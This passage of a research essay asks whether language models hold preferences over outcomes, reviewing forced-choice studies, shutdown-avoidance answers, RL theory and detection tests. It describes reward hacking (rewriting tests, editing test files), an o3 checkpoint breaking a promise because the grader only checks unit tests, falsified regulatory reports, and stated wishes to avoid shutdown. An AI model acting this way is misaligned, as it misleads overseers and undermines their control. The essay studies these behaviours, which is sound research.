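With the kayak first, $d$ changes sign. If $h = 3$ and $d = 0.2$, the model answers "A" 96.1% of the time with the horse first and 94.3% with the kayak first. Across both orders, it chooses the horse 50.9% of the time, which is too close to 50% to distinguish from chance in 20 trials. The gaps between the scores are 3.2 and 2.8, and half the difference between these gaps is $d$. Researchers could therefore look for a ranking in a base model that nearly always answers "A", provided they recorded the scores and not just the letters.

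Ajayi and colleagues included one base model, GLM-4.5 Base, as a baseline. Only 10.1% of its curves never fell, the lowest score of any model. Yet its curves were close to a steady trend, and position on the ladder helped to predict its choices for 99% of the ladders. A trend in either direction can score well on both of those measures. According to the paper's main results, 87.4% of the curves rose reliably as the outcomes improved, but an appendix describes a strong trend in the wrong direction, which would mean that the model tended to choose worse outcomes. Asking the model to compare steps of the same ladder would have helped to settle this, but the researchers didn't have the computing hardware at the time.

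The low score may partly reflect the scoring method. The assistants gave repeated answers, and their win rates were mostly near 0% or 100%, so many neighbouring steps probably tied and counted as passes. The researchers scored the base model from its token probabilities. If they used those probabilities directly as win rates, exact ties would almost never occur, and even a tiny dip would make a curve fail. The result therefore doesn't show whether GLM-4.5 Base has a sensible ranking.

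### Stating a wish not to be shut down

Earlier evidence comes from models' answers to questions about themselves. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues gave questionnaires to language models of different sizes. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals. Expressed preferences for avoiding shutdown also increased with more reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model based on people's judgements of its answers.

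The trend with size doesn't require a preference in the network. Stories about intelligent machines often include one that resists being switched off, and a larger network is better at predicting that such a character's reply will follow a question about shutdown. The increase with RLHF suggests that training can make this reply more likely, but a questionnaire can't show whether the training changed the character or gave the network an aim.

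*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* tests whether a small model chooses KEEP or STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. It rightly treats KEEP as a response that resembles self-preservation, not as proof of a motive. The online post *exploring language model behaviours for shutdown avoidance* argues that simple pattern matching probably isn't the only cause of shutdown avoidance, because a model acting as an agent reasoned about its goal and surroundings. That may be right, but predicting a character with a goal also involves predicting the character's reasoning.

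### Whose ranking is it?

One network can produce several consistent rankings of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B Instruct answer as various American politicians. Its rankings as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while its rankings as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. These rankings don't show that the network shares the preferences of all three politicians. When the prompt names no one, the answers may still be those of a character, the assistant that post-training taught the network to portray.

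GPT-4o's ranking stayed much the same when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, relabelled the options or placed the questions after software code. The ranking is therefore unlikely to depend on one particular wording. These checks don't show whether it belongs to the network or to the assistant character the network plays, because that character answered every time.

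To test whether the assistant's ranking of outcomes comes from the network or from the assistant's character, researchers could have the network choose on behalf of many unrelated people, such as a farmer in a novel and a witness in a court record, and ask human readers what each person would choose. If the network's answers differed from the readers' in the same direction for every person, the bias would belong to the network. If the answers matched, the ranking would more likely be part of the assistant's character.

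Shared training text would explain why models from different developers rank outcomes so similarly. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar rankings, and suggest that overlapping pretraining data is a major cause. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the competition experiment, reports that the seven models in that experiment also had broadly similar preferences, and ranked saving people from sub-Saharan Africa well above saving people from Western Europe.

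Liu and colleagues tested the influence of text directly, though in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. They chose survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, then trained eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B on different mixtures of the two parties' answers. On questions the training covered, the copies agreed with Democrats between 0% and 99% of the time, counting only answers that matched one of the two parties. In the wider study, the training also shifted models' answers to questions it hadn't covered, though by less. The fine-tuning still trained the network to predict text, so prediction alone can produce consistent political preferences in a model's answers.

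The equivalent experiment for pretraining would train several base models from scratch on text with different mixtures of opinion, much as Tice and colleagues did with text about AI. If the models' rankings followed the mixtures, that would show the rankings came from the text. It wouldn't show whether the models act on those rankings, since people learn many of their values from others and still act on them.

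Question format is the easiest explanation for consistent choices to test. Researchers can swap the order of the options, rewrite each outcome at several lengths, and include pairs of meaningless phrases to measure how the model answers when there is nothing to prefer. A ranking that holds up under these tests depends on what the options describe, although it could still belong to a character or reflect common opinion.

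Researchers haven't yet distinguished between these explanations by looking inside the network. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple classifiers to estimate an outcome's utility from the models' internal activity, and the classifiers were more accurate for larger models. But a network needs information about which outcomes people value in order to predict what they will write and do, so finding this information in it isn't evidence of a preference.

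The most basic difficulty is that an outcome preference concerns what an output brings about, but answering "A" in a forced-choice test doesn't bring about the outcome that A describes. Mazeika and colleagues came closest to testing this with 20 short scenarios in which one state makes another more likely, such as working hard making a promotion more likely. The larger the model, the more closely the utility of the first state matched that state's chance of leading to a good result. The match was much worse when they substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

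They take this as evidence that models value some outcomes as means to others. The rankings do reflect how the world usually works, but a network could learn to rank hard work highly because writing about careers praises it, without considering what it leads to. A better test would be to tell the model that its employer now promotes the laziest staff, and see whether hard work falls in its ranking. If it did, the model would be taking consequences into account, but so would a network predicting an ambitious employee's answers.

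## What does reinforcement learning change?

One well-known argument is that a common form of RL only conditions a predictor, narrowing it to certain texts much as a prompt does. The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't rule out a preference over outcomes, because a predictor conditioned on high reward gives more probability to whatever words lead to high reward. Experiments on OpenAI's reasoning model o3 also suggest that, as RL went on, its behaviour came to depend more on what its grader rewards.

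### RL as conditioning

Developers often penalise the network for drifting away from the model they started with. Write $\pi_0(x)$ for the probability the base model gives to a whole text $x$, $\pi(x)$ for the probability under the network in training, and $r(x)$ for the reward. Training then raises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right].$$

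The KL divergence measures how far the network has drifted. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible network is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Their appendix proves this for $\beta = 1$, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof for any $\beta$. Taking logarithms of the formula gives $r(x) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)} + \beta \ln Z$. Putting this into $J$ cancels $\pi_0$ and leaves

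$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Training can't change the first term, and the second is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and $\beta = 1$, then $\pi^*$ is the base model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive.

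A program can produce the same distribution without changing any weights. It samples a text from the base model, keeps it with probability $e^{(r(x)-r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, and otherwise discards it and tries again. If the base model has no preferences over outcomes, it still has none when its samples are filtered this way, and a network trained to the optimum would produce the same texts with the same probabilities.

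### Three answers to a failing program

Suppose a user asks a model to repair a program, and the reward is how many of two tests the program passes. The model can fix part of the program, rewrite the tests so that they pass, or admit that it can't do the repair.

| Output | Reward | Base model | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.2$ | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits failure | 0 | 70% | 44.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
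| Fixes part of the program | 1 | 29% | 50.5% | 16.3% | 0% |
| Rewrites the tests | 2 | 1% | 4.7% | 83.4% | 100% |

At $\beta = 1$, the formula multiplies the three base probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, then rescales them, and the resulting distribution still resembles the base model's. At $\beta = 0.2$, the factors are 1, 148 and 22,026, and the trained model usually produces an output that the base model produced once in a hundred attempts.

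Without a penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the output with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and note that it would happen even if the reward perfectly captured what people want. They conclude that the method succeeds because of the penalty. RL without it degrades the model, and a related method that moves the model towards a target distribution instead of maximising reward gets comparable results.

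Calling RL "conditioning" is therefore less reassuring when $\beta$ is small. An output that the base model gives a one-in-a-billion probability becomes as likely as a very common one if its reward is higher by $\beta \ln 10^9 \approx 20.7\beta$. That is about 21 extra tests at $\beta = 1$, but only about a fifth of a test at $\beta = 0.01$.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues also doubt that the penalty matters much in practice. It often changes little compared with stopping training once the network has drifted a certain distance. They cite a finding that, for the same amount of drift, the penalty yields a higher measured reward than stopping early, but no more of what the reward was supposed to measure.

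### Conditioning on reward is a way of steering

The formula for whole texts also fixes the probability of each token. If $s$ is the text so far and $w$ a possible next token, then

$$\pi^*(w \mid s) \propto \pi_0(w \mid s)\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid s, w\right].$$

The last factor is an average over all the ways the base model might finish the text after $w$. A token therefore becomes more likely if it tends to lead to high reward. This never happens in pretraining, where each token is scored separately and the rest of the text is fixed. If the reward is whether a customer buys something, the conditioned predictor favours words that lead to a purchase. By the behavioural standard, it has a preference for purchases, even if the base model was harmless.

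The comparison with conditioning also assumes that the model writes the whole text. An agent's record includes replies from software tools and people, which training can't change. Suppose an agent can use a safe method that always earns 1 point or a risky one that earns 5 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise. The base model picks each half the time, and $\beta = 1$. Conditioning its records on high reward gives the risky method a probability of 85%, because many of the highest-scoring records are lucky gambles. RL gives it 38%, because the risky method earns half a point on average. Conditioning on a high score also raises the probability that the agent was lucky, whereas RL favours actions for the reward they bring about. So the more a model works as an agent, the less accurately "conditioning" describes its training.

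### What a score leaves open

RL was once a small adjustment at the end of training. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reports that it now uses more computing power than pretraining on balance, much of it to generate the attempts. Reflection AI pretrained its model Beam on 6,144 chips for just under four weeks, then ran RL on 10,500 chips for four weeks, with over 100 million attempts.

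Even so, that is little information about what the model should do. If a grader only passes or fails each attempt, 100 million attempts supply at most 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes. By comparison, the small base model OLMo 2 1B received about four trillion separate corrections in pretraining. When feedback is this sparse and comes only at the end of a task, many aims can fit it equally well. A network may write the same working program whether it is trying to help the user, please the grader, or avoid modification so that it can do something else later.

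Sparse feedback also limits how much RL can build from scratch. If the base model uses a strategy once in a hundred attempts, making that strategy nearly certain takes less than 7 bits of information, whereas specifying an elaborate new aim would take far more. RL should therefore mostly strengthen what the network can already do. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025), training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected, but the outcome also depends on how likely the pattern was to begin with. Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivation" broadly enough to include a tendency to close every bracket in a program, so a motivation in their sense need not be a preference over outcomes.

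Nordby is optimistic that developers would notice if they turned a harmless predictor into a narrow maximizer. The *FAQ* argues that a strong optimizer exploits whatever its user forgot to specify, so the results are visibly worse and people have a reason to stop. This is plausible for a model that openly rewrites its tests, but less plausible for one that correctly anticipates what its grader will check, because its work looks just as good as that of a model trying to help.

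### Teaching o3 what its grader rewards

To tell such models apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) changed what a model believed about its grader and tested whether its behaviour changed too. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, used four checkpoints from a single RL run of o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

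The researchers fine-tuned each checkpoint on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides, using the ordinary next-token loss. These documents described what the grader and some other authority preferred, but never showed a model acting on those preferences, so there was no behaviour to imitate. The researchers didn't state the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model may suspect a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that.

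In early trials, the documents described only one authority, and the results were confusing. A model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. The documents in the final method therefore described two authorities with opposite preferences. One copy of the checkpoint learned that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones, and another copy learned the reverse. If both copies write what the grader prefers, a wish to please the leadership can't explain their choice.

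Højmark and colleagues did this for three points of coding style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. That took 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other three. Pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints hadn't simply become more responsive to authorities in general.

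They then tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, but can finish the job only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

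Changing the documents roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by 68 at the late one. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint wrote that the leadership counts any broken promise as a failure. It then wrote that the grader only runs unit tests, made the promise and broke it. The pattern was the same in a second task, which pressures the model to falsify a report to regulators.

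The late checkpoint had broken the promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. Documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the job barely changed that rate, while documents describing one that rewards honesty nearly stopped the lying. We would expect this if the model had already assumed that finishing was rewarded. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, perhaps because they all mention honesty so often.

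### How far the o3 result goes

To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each to please one authority. The method usually identified the right authority, although the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, had trained by RL on coding tasks, where the models learned to cheat by editing the test files. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points in the gpt-oss-120b version, compared with 33 in the original model, and 15 points in the Kimi K2.5 version, compared with 2 in the original. The documents never mentioned test files, so the cheating models had learned something broader than how to edit them.

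The rise during o3's training was clear on short Python problems and in the promise task, but results were mixed on longer coding exercises and on tasks that included a moral dilemma. All the o3 evidence comes from a single run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on versions of OLMo 3 from before and after RL, which found no such effect. This counts against the idea that any amount of RL makes a model seek reward. It isn't decisive, because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model may only mean that the documents failed. OLMo 3 may also have had much less RL than o3.

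The experiment is closer to a counterfactual test than the forced-choice studies were, because the early and late checkpoints received the same kinds of documents and only the late one responded strongly. RL had changed how the network used information about the reward its output would get.

This doesn't show that the network has a preference for reward itself, because the definition of reward-seeking is meant to include a model that tries to satisfy its grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The definition treats reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input. A checkpoint might take its grader into account in coding tasks but not in conversation, in which case it has no unconditional preference in Nordby's sense. The study also has no base model for comparison, since even its earliest checkpoint had been through some RL.

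### Why a general strategy can spread

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during RL. It describes and measures the training pressures that raise or lower a trait's frequency, and the researchers tested it on several models and RL setups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

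A simplified example shows why. Suppose that each environment has its own trick, such as always sorting the input first, and that each trick starts out 10,000 times as common as the general strategy of working out what the grader checks. Both earn full reward in the trick's own environment, and every 100 training steps in an environment double the weight of whatever earns reward there. If all 2,000 training steps take place in one environment, both double 20 times, and the trick stays 10,000 times as common. If the steps are split evenly over 20 environments, each trick doubles only once, but the general strategy still doubles 20 times because it works everywhere, so it ends up about 52 times as common as any one trick.

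The example leaves out that RL can only reinforce what the model tries. A strategy that the model almost never tries earns almost no reward, so strategies that are more common early on tend to increase their lead. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores this "rich-get-richer" effect and how it depends on the model's state before RL. But a strategy that starts out rare can still take hold. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more varied training can always make up for reward-seeking being rarer at the start, and the variety required follows roughly a power law.

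But variety alone doesn't explain why a model would serve its grader instead of its user. Working out what the user wants is also a general strategy, and it earns just as much reward wherever the grader is accurate. Serving the grader has an advantage only where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants, for example where rewriting a test earns more than admitting failure. Better graders would remove that advantage, but they wouldn't necessarily undo reward-seeking that had already developed. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that predicts its grader correctly gets full reward, so training has nothing to correct.

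### In the character, the network or the task

If RL produces a preference for high scores, that preference could belong to the assistant character or to the network, or it could be a habit that only certain tasks trigger.

The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues proposed in 2026, attributes any preferences over outcomes to the character the network portrays. On this view, pretraining teaches a network to portray many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant, without making the network identify with it. This selection is conditioning applied to characters instead of texts. Suppose the base model continues a programmer's work as a careful person 90% of the time and as a cheat 10% of the time, and that the careful programmer passes 30% of the tests and the cheat 90%. Each pass triples the odds that the programmer is a cheat, so five passes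 raise them from 1:9 to 27:1.

If programmers who cheat in the training text also tend to lie to their clients, a model rewarded for cheating will lie more too, even though nobody rewarded lying. This would explain why, in earlier work that Højmark and colleagues cite, training on open cheating made models misbehave on unrelated prompts. It would also explain why telling the model during training that cheating is allowed partly helps, since a programmer who follows instructions isn't cheating.

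Alternatively, RL may change the network underneath all its characters. Reward changes the weights that generate every character, whichever one is speaking. If the network learns a general routine for working out what earns reward, that routine could affect the pirate's choices as well as the assistant's. A third possibility is that the network has only learned what to do when it sees a test file, and has no preference to carry over into other situations.

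The three accounts make different predictions about a model that sought high scores on coding tasks as the assistant, once a prompt makes it play a pirate who doesn't care about scores:

| Location of the preference | Pirate, coding task | Assistant, ordinary chat | Pirate, ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant character | Disappears | Remains | Disappears |
| Network | Remains | Remains | Remains |
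| Habit tied to coding tasks | Remains | Disappears | Disappears |

The main experiments on o3 varied the task and the model's beliefs but not the character, so they can't separate the first two rows. They are evidence against very narrow habits, because a checkpoint was sensitive to its grader across tasks involving quotation marks, promises and regulatory reports. But nearly all of these were coding tasks, so a broader habit tied to coding remains possible.

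Other experiments show that RL can shift a network between characters with very little direction. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained the chat model Qwen3.5-2B 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, using the model's own 0-to-9 ratings of its answers as the reward. Before training, its answers always identified it as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. The trained versions took on identities ranging from Llama-3 to "the Guardian Angel of China", and each was largely consistent across different questions. These results are consistent with RL selecting among characters, with small differences early in a run determining which one is selected. Zhong describes the work as a toy project, and a 2-billion-parameter model may have little underlying its characters for RL to change.

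Some effects of post-training survive a change of character, such as the extra certainty that post-trained models show on their own writing. G. and Lindsey instructed five models to act as pirates, then as scientists. In each role, each model was more certain on text it had written than on text the others had written in the same role. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was more certain on its own text when it read in the same role it had written in, and most certain when that role was the default assistant. The effect therefore depends partly on the network and partly on the character. A preference produced by RL might also depend on both, although being more certain about one's own text isn't a preference.

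RL can also make it harder to remove a trait by changing the character the model plays. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) followed an earlier OpenAI study and rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. Afterwards, the model held up better against prompts designed to push it into a harmful character, although the results on other models were much weaker. The improvement could mean that the network carries the trait into whatever character it plays, or that it keeps playing the assistant. Telling these apart would require looking at what the model does when it has clearly taken on the new role.

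## Which tests could detect a preference over outcomes?

The most direct test changes what an answer leads to while keeping the evidence for it the same, then measures whether the model assigns the answer different odds. This test can work before and after RL, although the published version covers only instruction-tuned models. Testers can also look for prediction errors that favour one kind of outcome, search for prompts that bring out a hidden tendency, or examine the network's internal activity. Each method can give a positive result when the model has no preference over outcomes, so much of the effort goes into controls.

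Researchers have planted hidden behaviours in models to find out how often an audit would catch a real problem. In one large study, average success rates ranged from about 20% to almost 90%, depending on the model's training and the auditor's tools.

### Swapping the consequences

Suppose a base model has to complete a handwriting expert's report on a letter from 1840. The report describes the ink, paper and spelling, and ends with a verdict of "genuine" or "forged". A covering note explains that a hospital inherits an estate if the letter is genuine, and a casino inherits it if the letter is forged. A second version of the document swaps the hospital and the casino and changes nothing else. The evidence in the report is the same in both versions, so a network that responds only to that evidence should give "genuine" the same probability in each. A network that favours hospitals should give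 "genuine" a higher probability when that verdict benefits the hospital.

Let $P_h$ be the model's probabilities when "genuine" benefits the hospital, and $P_c$ its probabilities when "genuine" benefits the casino. The shift in log-odds is

$$d = \ln\frac{P_h(\text{genuine})}{P_h(\text{forged})} - \ln\frac{P_c(\text{genuine})}{P_c(\text{forged})}.$$

If the evidence is evenly balanced, a shift of 0.02 means a probability of 50.25% instead of 49.75%. A single pair of documents can't reveal so small an effect, because incidental details of the wording also move the odds. The number of pairs a tester needs is

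$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,s}{\delta}\right)^2,$$

where $\delta$ is the average shift to detect and $s$ is the standard deviation of the shift from pair to pair. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of size $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.02$ and $s = 0.5$, the formula gives $70^2 = 4{,}900$ pairs. Both inputs are illustrations, not measurements. A shift ten times as large would need only 49 pairs.

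As with forced-choice questions, it helps to record the probabilities as well as the answers. A tester who saw only the verdicts would need about 157,000 of them on each version to detect the same shift.

The pairs also have to differ from one another. Suppose a tester writes 100 cases and rewords each one 49 times. If the shifts within a case have a correlation of 0.1, the 4,900 pairs provide about as much information as 845 independent ones.

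An accurate predictor with no preference could still show a shift, because some experts would slant a verdict to help a hospital. Testers can account for this by varying the expert's interests. Suppose $d$ is 0.30 when the expert sits on the hospital's board and −0.26 when the expert owns shares in the casino. Most of the effect then depends on the expert's interests, and only the average, 0.02, might come from a preference of the network's own. Even that could reflect how people really behave if board members slant their verdicts slightly more than shareholders do, so testers would also want verdicts from human readers of the same documents.

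Word associations could also cause the shift, since "genuine" and "hospital" both have pleasant connotations. A control document could keep both words but add that a court has already paid out the estate, so the verdict no longer affects who gets the money. If the shift persists in the control, the wording probably explains it.

The same test works on an assistant, but a positive result has more possible explanations. The assistant character may have learned to be kind to hospitals, or the model may expect a grader to reward that. In their o3 experiment, Højmark and colleagues made a related swap between what the model believed its grader wanted and what it believed another authority wanted.

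Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition was also an outcome swap, applied to whole pieces of writing instead of single answers. Besides asking judges which entry was better, they looked for differences the judges might have missed. A program counted words and measured vocabulary, and another language model, which didn't know the prizes, compared entries on qualities such as depth of argument. A plea for effort made incident reports 66 words longer on average and essays 17 words longer. Exchanging a favoured prize for a disfavoured one made no difference that remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

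The method is not very sensitive, though. The confidence interval for the prize includes shifts of up to 0.14 in log-odds towards the entry with the preferred prize, which is seven times the shift in the handwriting example.

How a long text ends may also matter more than small shifts in single answers. According to Bengio and colleagues, a system shows a behavioural sign of intention when it reliably produces an outcome that undirected behaviour would almost never reach. One test, still only a proposal, would have a model finish several hundred stories about disputed estates that a hospital might inherit. The tester would add obstacles along the way, such as a fire that destroys the will. If the hospital still inherited in nine out of ten of the model's endings, but in only half of the endings human writers gave the same stories, the model would appear to be finding new ways to reach the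 same outcome. To rule out a general tendency towards happy endings, the set should include stories in which the hospital is the villain.

### Errors that favour one outcome

A model is well calibrated if the things to which it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Poor calibration alone is no sign of a preference, because a model can be overconfident about everything. A preference should make the errors lean in one direction. To measure the lean, let $p_i$ be the probability the model gives to one kind of ending in document $i$, such as the hospital winning its case, and let $o_i$ be 1 if the document really ends that way and 0 if it doesn't. Then

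$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i).$$

Suppose the hospital wins in half of the documents. A model that gives it a 90% chance when the correct figure is 80%, and equally often a 10% chance when the correct figure is 20%, is overconfident, but its errors cancel and $B = 0$. A model whose probabilities are all 3 points too high has $B = 0.03$. The second model would get a much better ordinary calibration score, even though it is the only one whose errors favour an outcome.

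The test suits base models because their predictions can be compared with the text they learned to predict. Nordby argues in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) that goal-directed behaviour which conflicts with predicting a body of text must show up as a bias relative to that text. If a base model shows no bias toward an outcome on a large sample of documents like those it trained on, it isn't noticeably favouring that outcome when it predicts other people's writing.

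A network that steers only its own stories would pass a test that uses only human-written ones. To detect this steering, researchers could cut off the model's stories just before a character answers "yes" or "no" and ask people to continue them. Suppose the model gives "yes" a 90% probability in these stories, but people choose it half the time. If the model and people agree on stories by human authors, the model is treating its own text differently. This test doesn't require a true ending, because the model's predictions are compared with the human continuations instead.

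The most likely cause of a false alarm is a mismatch between the test documents and the training text. Newspapers report bridge collapses but seldom mention the thousands of bridges that stay up, so a model trained on a lot of news may assign too high a probability to collapses in an engineer's files. The test also needs many documents, because each one provides only one outcome. Detecting a lean of half a percentage point takes about 78,000 documents, again at 80% power and the 5% significance level.

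After post-training, the probabilities a model assigns to its next words are a poor measure of what it expects. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which the *FAQ* cites, found that post-training harmed the model's calibration. Nordby suggests this may be because human feedback implies that the model should behave like a bureaucrat, with odd effects on its confidence. More recently, G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models are more certain when they read their own writing, so a comparison of calibration before and after post-training should use text from the same outside authors.

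RL can also create a lean by design, since it makes rewarded answers more probable. Such a lean shows what training rewarded, which the developer may already know. A better test after RL is to ask the model for the probabilities of events the developer can check, and measure the lean in its answers. That lean could still come from the assistant's character, for example if post-training taught it to be encouraging.

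### Repeating the test during training

A single result is hard to interpret because many incidental features of the prompts affect it. Running the same prompts on successive checkpoints controls for features whose effect stays constant. If the shift in the handwriting test rises from 0.05 in a base model to 0.40 in the same model after RL, the wording probably doesn't explain the increase. Højmark and colleagues used this design on o3, and Šekrst tracked a base model's statements about itself through pretraining.

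Comparing checkpoints can also take fewer prompts. Suppose the shift varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.5 at both checkpoints, and the shifts at the two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.8. The change between checkpoints then has a standard deviation of 0.32, and detecting an average change of 0.02 takes about 2,000 pairs instead of 4,900. With a correlation below 0.5, the comparison would need more pairs than testing one checkpoint.

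The main alternative explanation for a growing shift is that the model has become better at understanding the text. An early checkpoint may be unaffected by the covering note about the will because it can't interpret the note. A later one can, and its predictions take into account that trustees sometimes distort the truth. The tester should therefore check whether each checkpoint can identify who inherits, and compare the shift in its predictions with the shift in human readers' predictions. A shift that grows toward the human one suggests better prediction, but one that grows past it needs another explanation.

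Testers should also choose the comparison in advance. If they test 20 independent checkpoints at the 5% level and none has a real shift, they have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. If developers release the checkpoint with the smallest measured shift, they are selecting for a good score, which makes the score weaker evidence about that model.

### Letting an algorithm write the prompt

A model may have a tendency that no tester's prompt brings out, so Nordby's method uses an algorithm to search for a prompt that does. A network turns each token into a list of numbers, and an ordinary prompt can use only the lists that belong to the vocabulary, while a "soft prompt" can use any numbers. The algorithm adjusts the soft prompt to make the target text as probable as it can, using the same kind of gradient-based correction that trained the network, but leaves the network's weights fixed.

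Nordby uses the length of the prompt to measure how far a model is from a behaviour. If $L(M,D,n)$ is the loss of model $M$ on examples $D$ of the behaviour with the best soft prompt of $n$ tokens, and $T$ is the loss that counts as success, then the "conditional distance" is

$$C(M,D,T) = \min\{n : L(M,D,n) \le T\}.$$

Four soft tokens were enough to get small base models from the Pythia series to repeat a single token with a loss close to zero. On chess, the 70-million-parameter model kept improving up to about 512 soft tokens, and even the larger of the two models that Nordby tested on the game struggled to produce legal moves.

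In *Soft prompts for evaluation*, a February 2024 forum post, Nordby explains that one worry behind the method was fragility, meaning that a user could accidentally nudge a goal agnostic model into acting as a deceptive optimizer. Measuring the distance to milder behaviours, and how that distance changes as models grow, could give some warning.

The method can also test whether a model predicts less accurately than it could. If a network made its predictions slightly worse in order to steer outcomes, a soft prompt trained only to improve prediction might turn off the steering and lower the loss. Nordby tried this on three Pythia models. On text from the collection they were trained on, the 410-million-parameter model had a loss of 2.64 without a soft prompt and 2.66 with one, at every soft prompt length from 1 to 64 tokens. The other two models didn't improve either.

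This is one of the few pieces of direct evidence on base models, but the models were tiny, and average loss, like average entropy, barely changes when only a few predictions do. If a model gave 90% instead of the correct 50% on one prediction in a thousand, its average loss would rise by only about 0.0005, too little to see in losses reported to two decimal places.

A fall in loss could have had other causes. The prompt may adapt the model to text unlike its training data, or the extra tokens may let the network do more computation. A long soft prompt can also create a behaviour instead of revealing one, since 64 tokens of 1,024 numbers each give the algorithm 65,536 values to adjust. One way round this would be to compare how many soft tokens are needed for each of two mirror-image targets. If four make a model end its stories with the hospital inheriting, and it takes forty to make the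 casino inherit, the network is biased towards hospitals, although stories in its training text may have the same bias.

Soft prompts can test how firmly post-training has fixed a model's character. Nordby trained them to turn the chat version of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, back into a plain text predictor. The chat model's loss on general web text was 0.0245 higher than the base model's with no soft prompt, and 0.0087 higher when both had 64 soft tokens. With its soft prompt, the chat model still tended to write dialogues, but the assistant in them was far more willing to go along with questionable requests. So a good result for this assistant under ordinary prompts wouldn't apply to everything the same weights can produce.

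Failing to bring out a behaviour is weaker evidence than succeeding. Nordby had one graphics card, stopped most training runs before they had finished improving, and says that a strong attempt would need several prompts trained with different settings. The post proposes checking the method by having one team fine-tune a behaviour into a model, then trying to bring it out with soft prompts. If the soft prompts fail, their failure on other models is little evidence that those models lack the behaviour.

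### Looking for values inside the network

Researchers can also look for a representation of how good something is, then alter it to see whether the model's choices change. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal activity fitted to predict a quantity of interest.

What the probe learns depends on the quantity it is trained to predict. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) describes probes that distinguish answers labelled as preferred in a dataset from those labelled as rejected. Such a probe can show that a network represents what raters like, but this isn't evidence that the network has a preference. The same limitation applies to the classifiers that Mazeika and colleagues trained.

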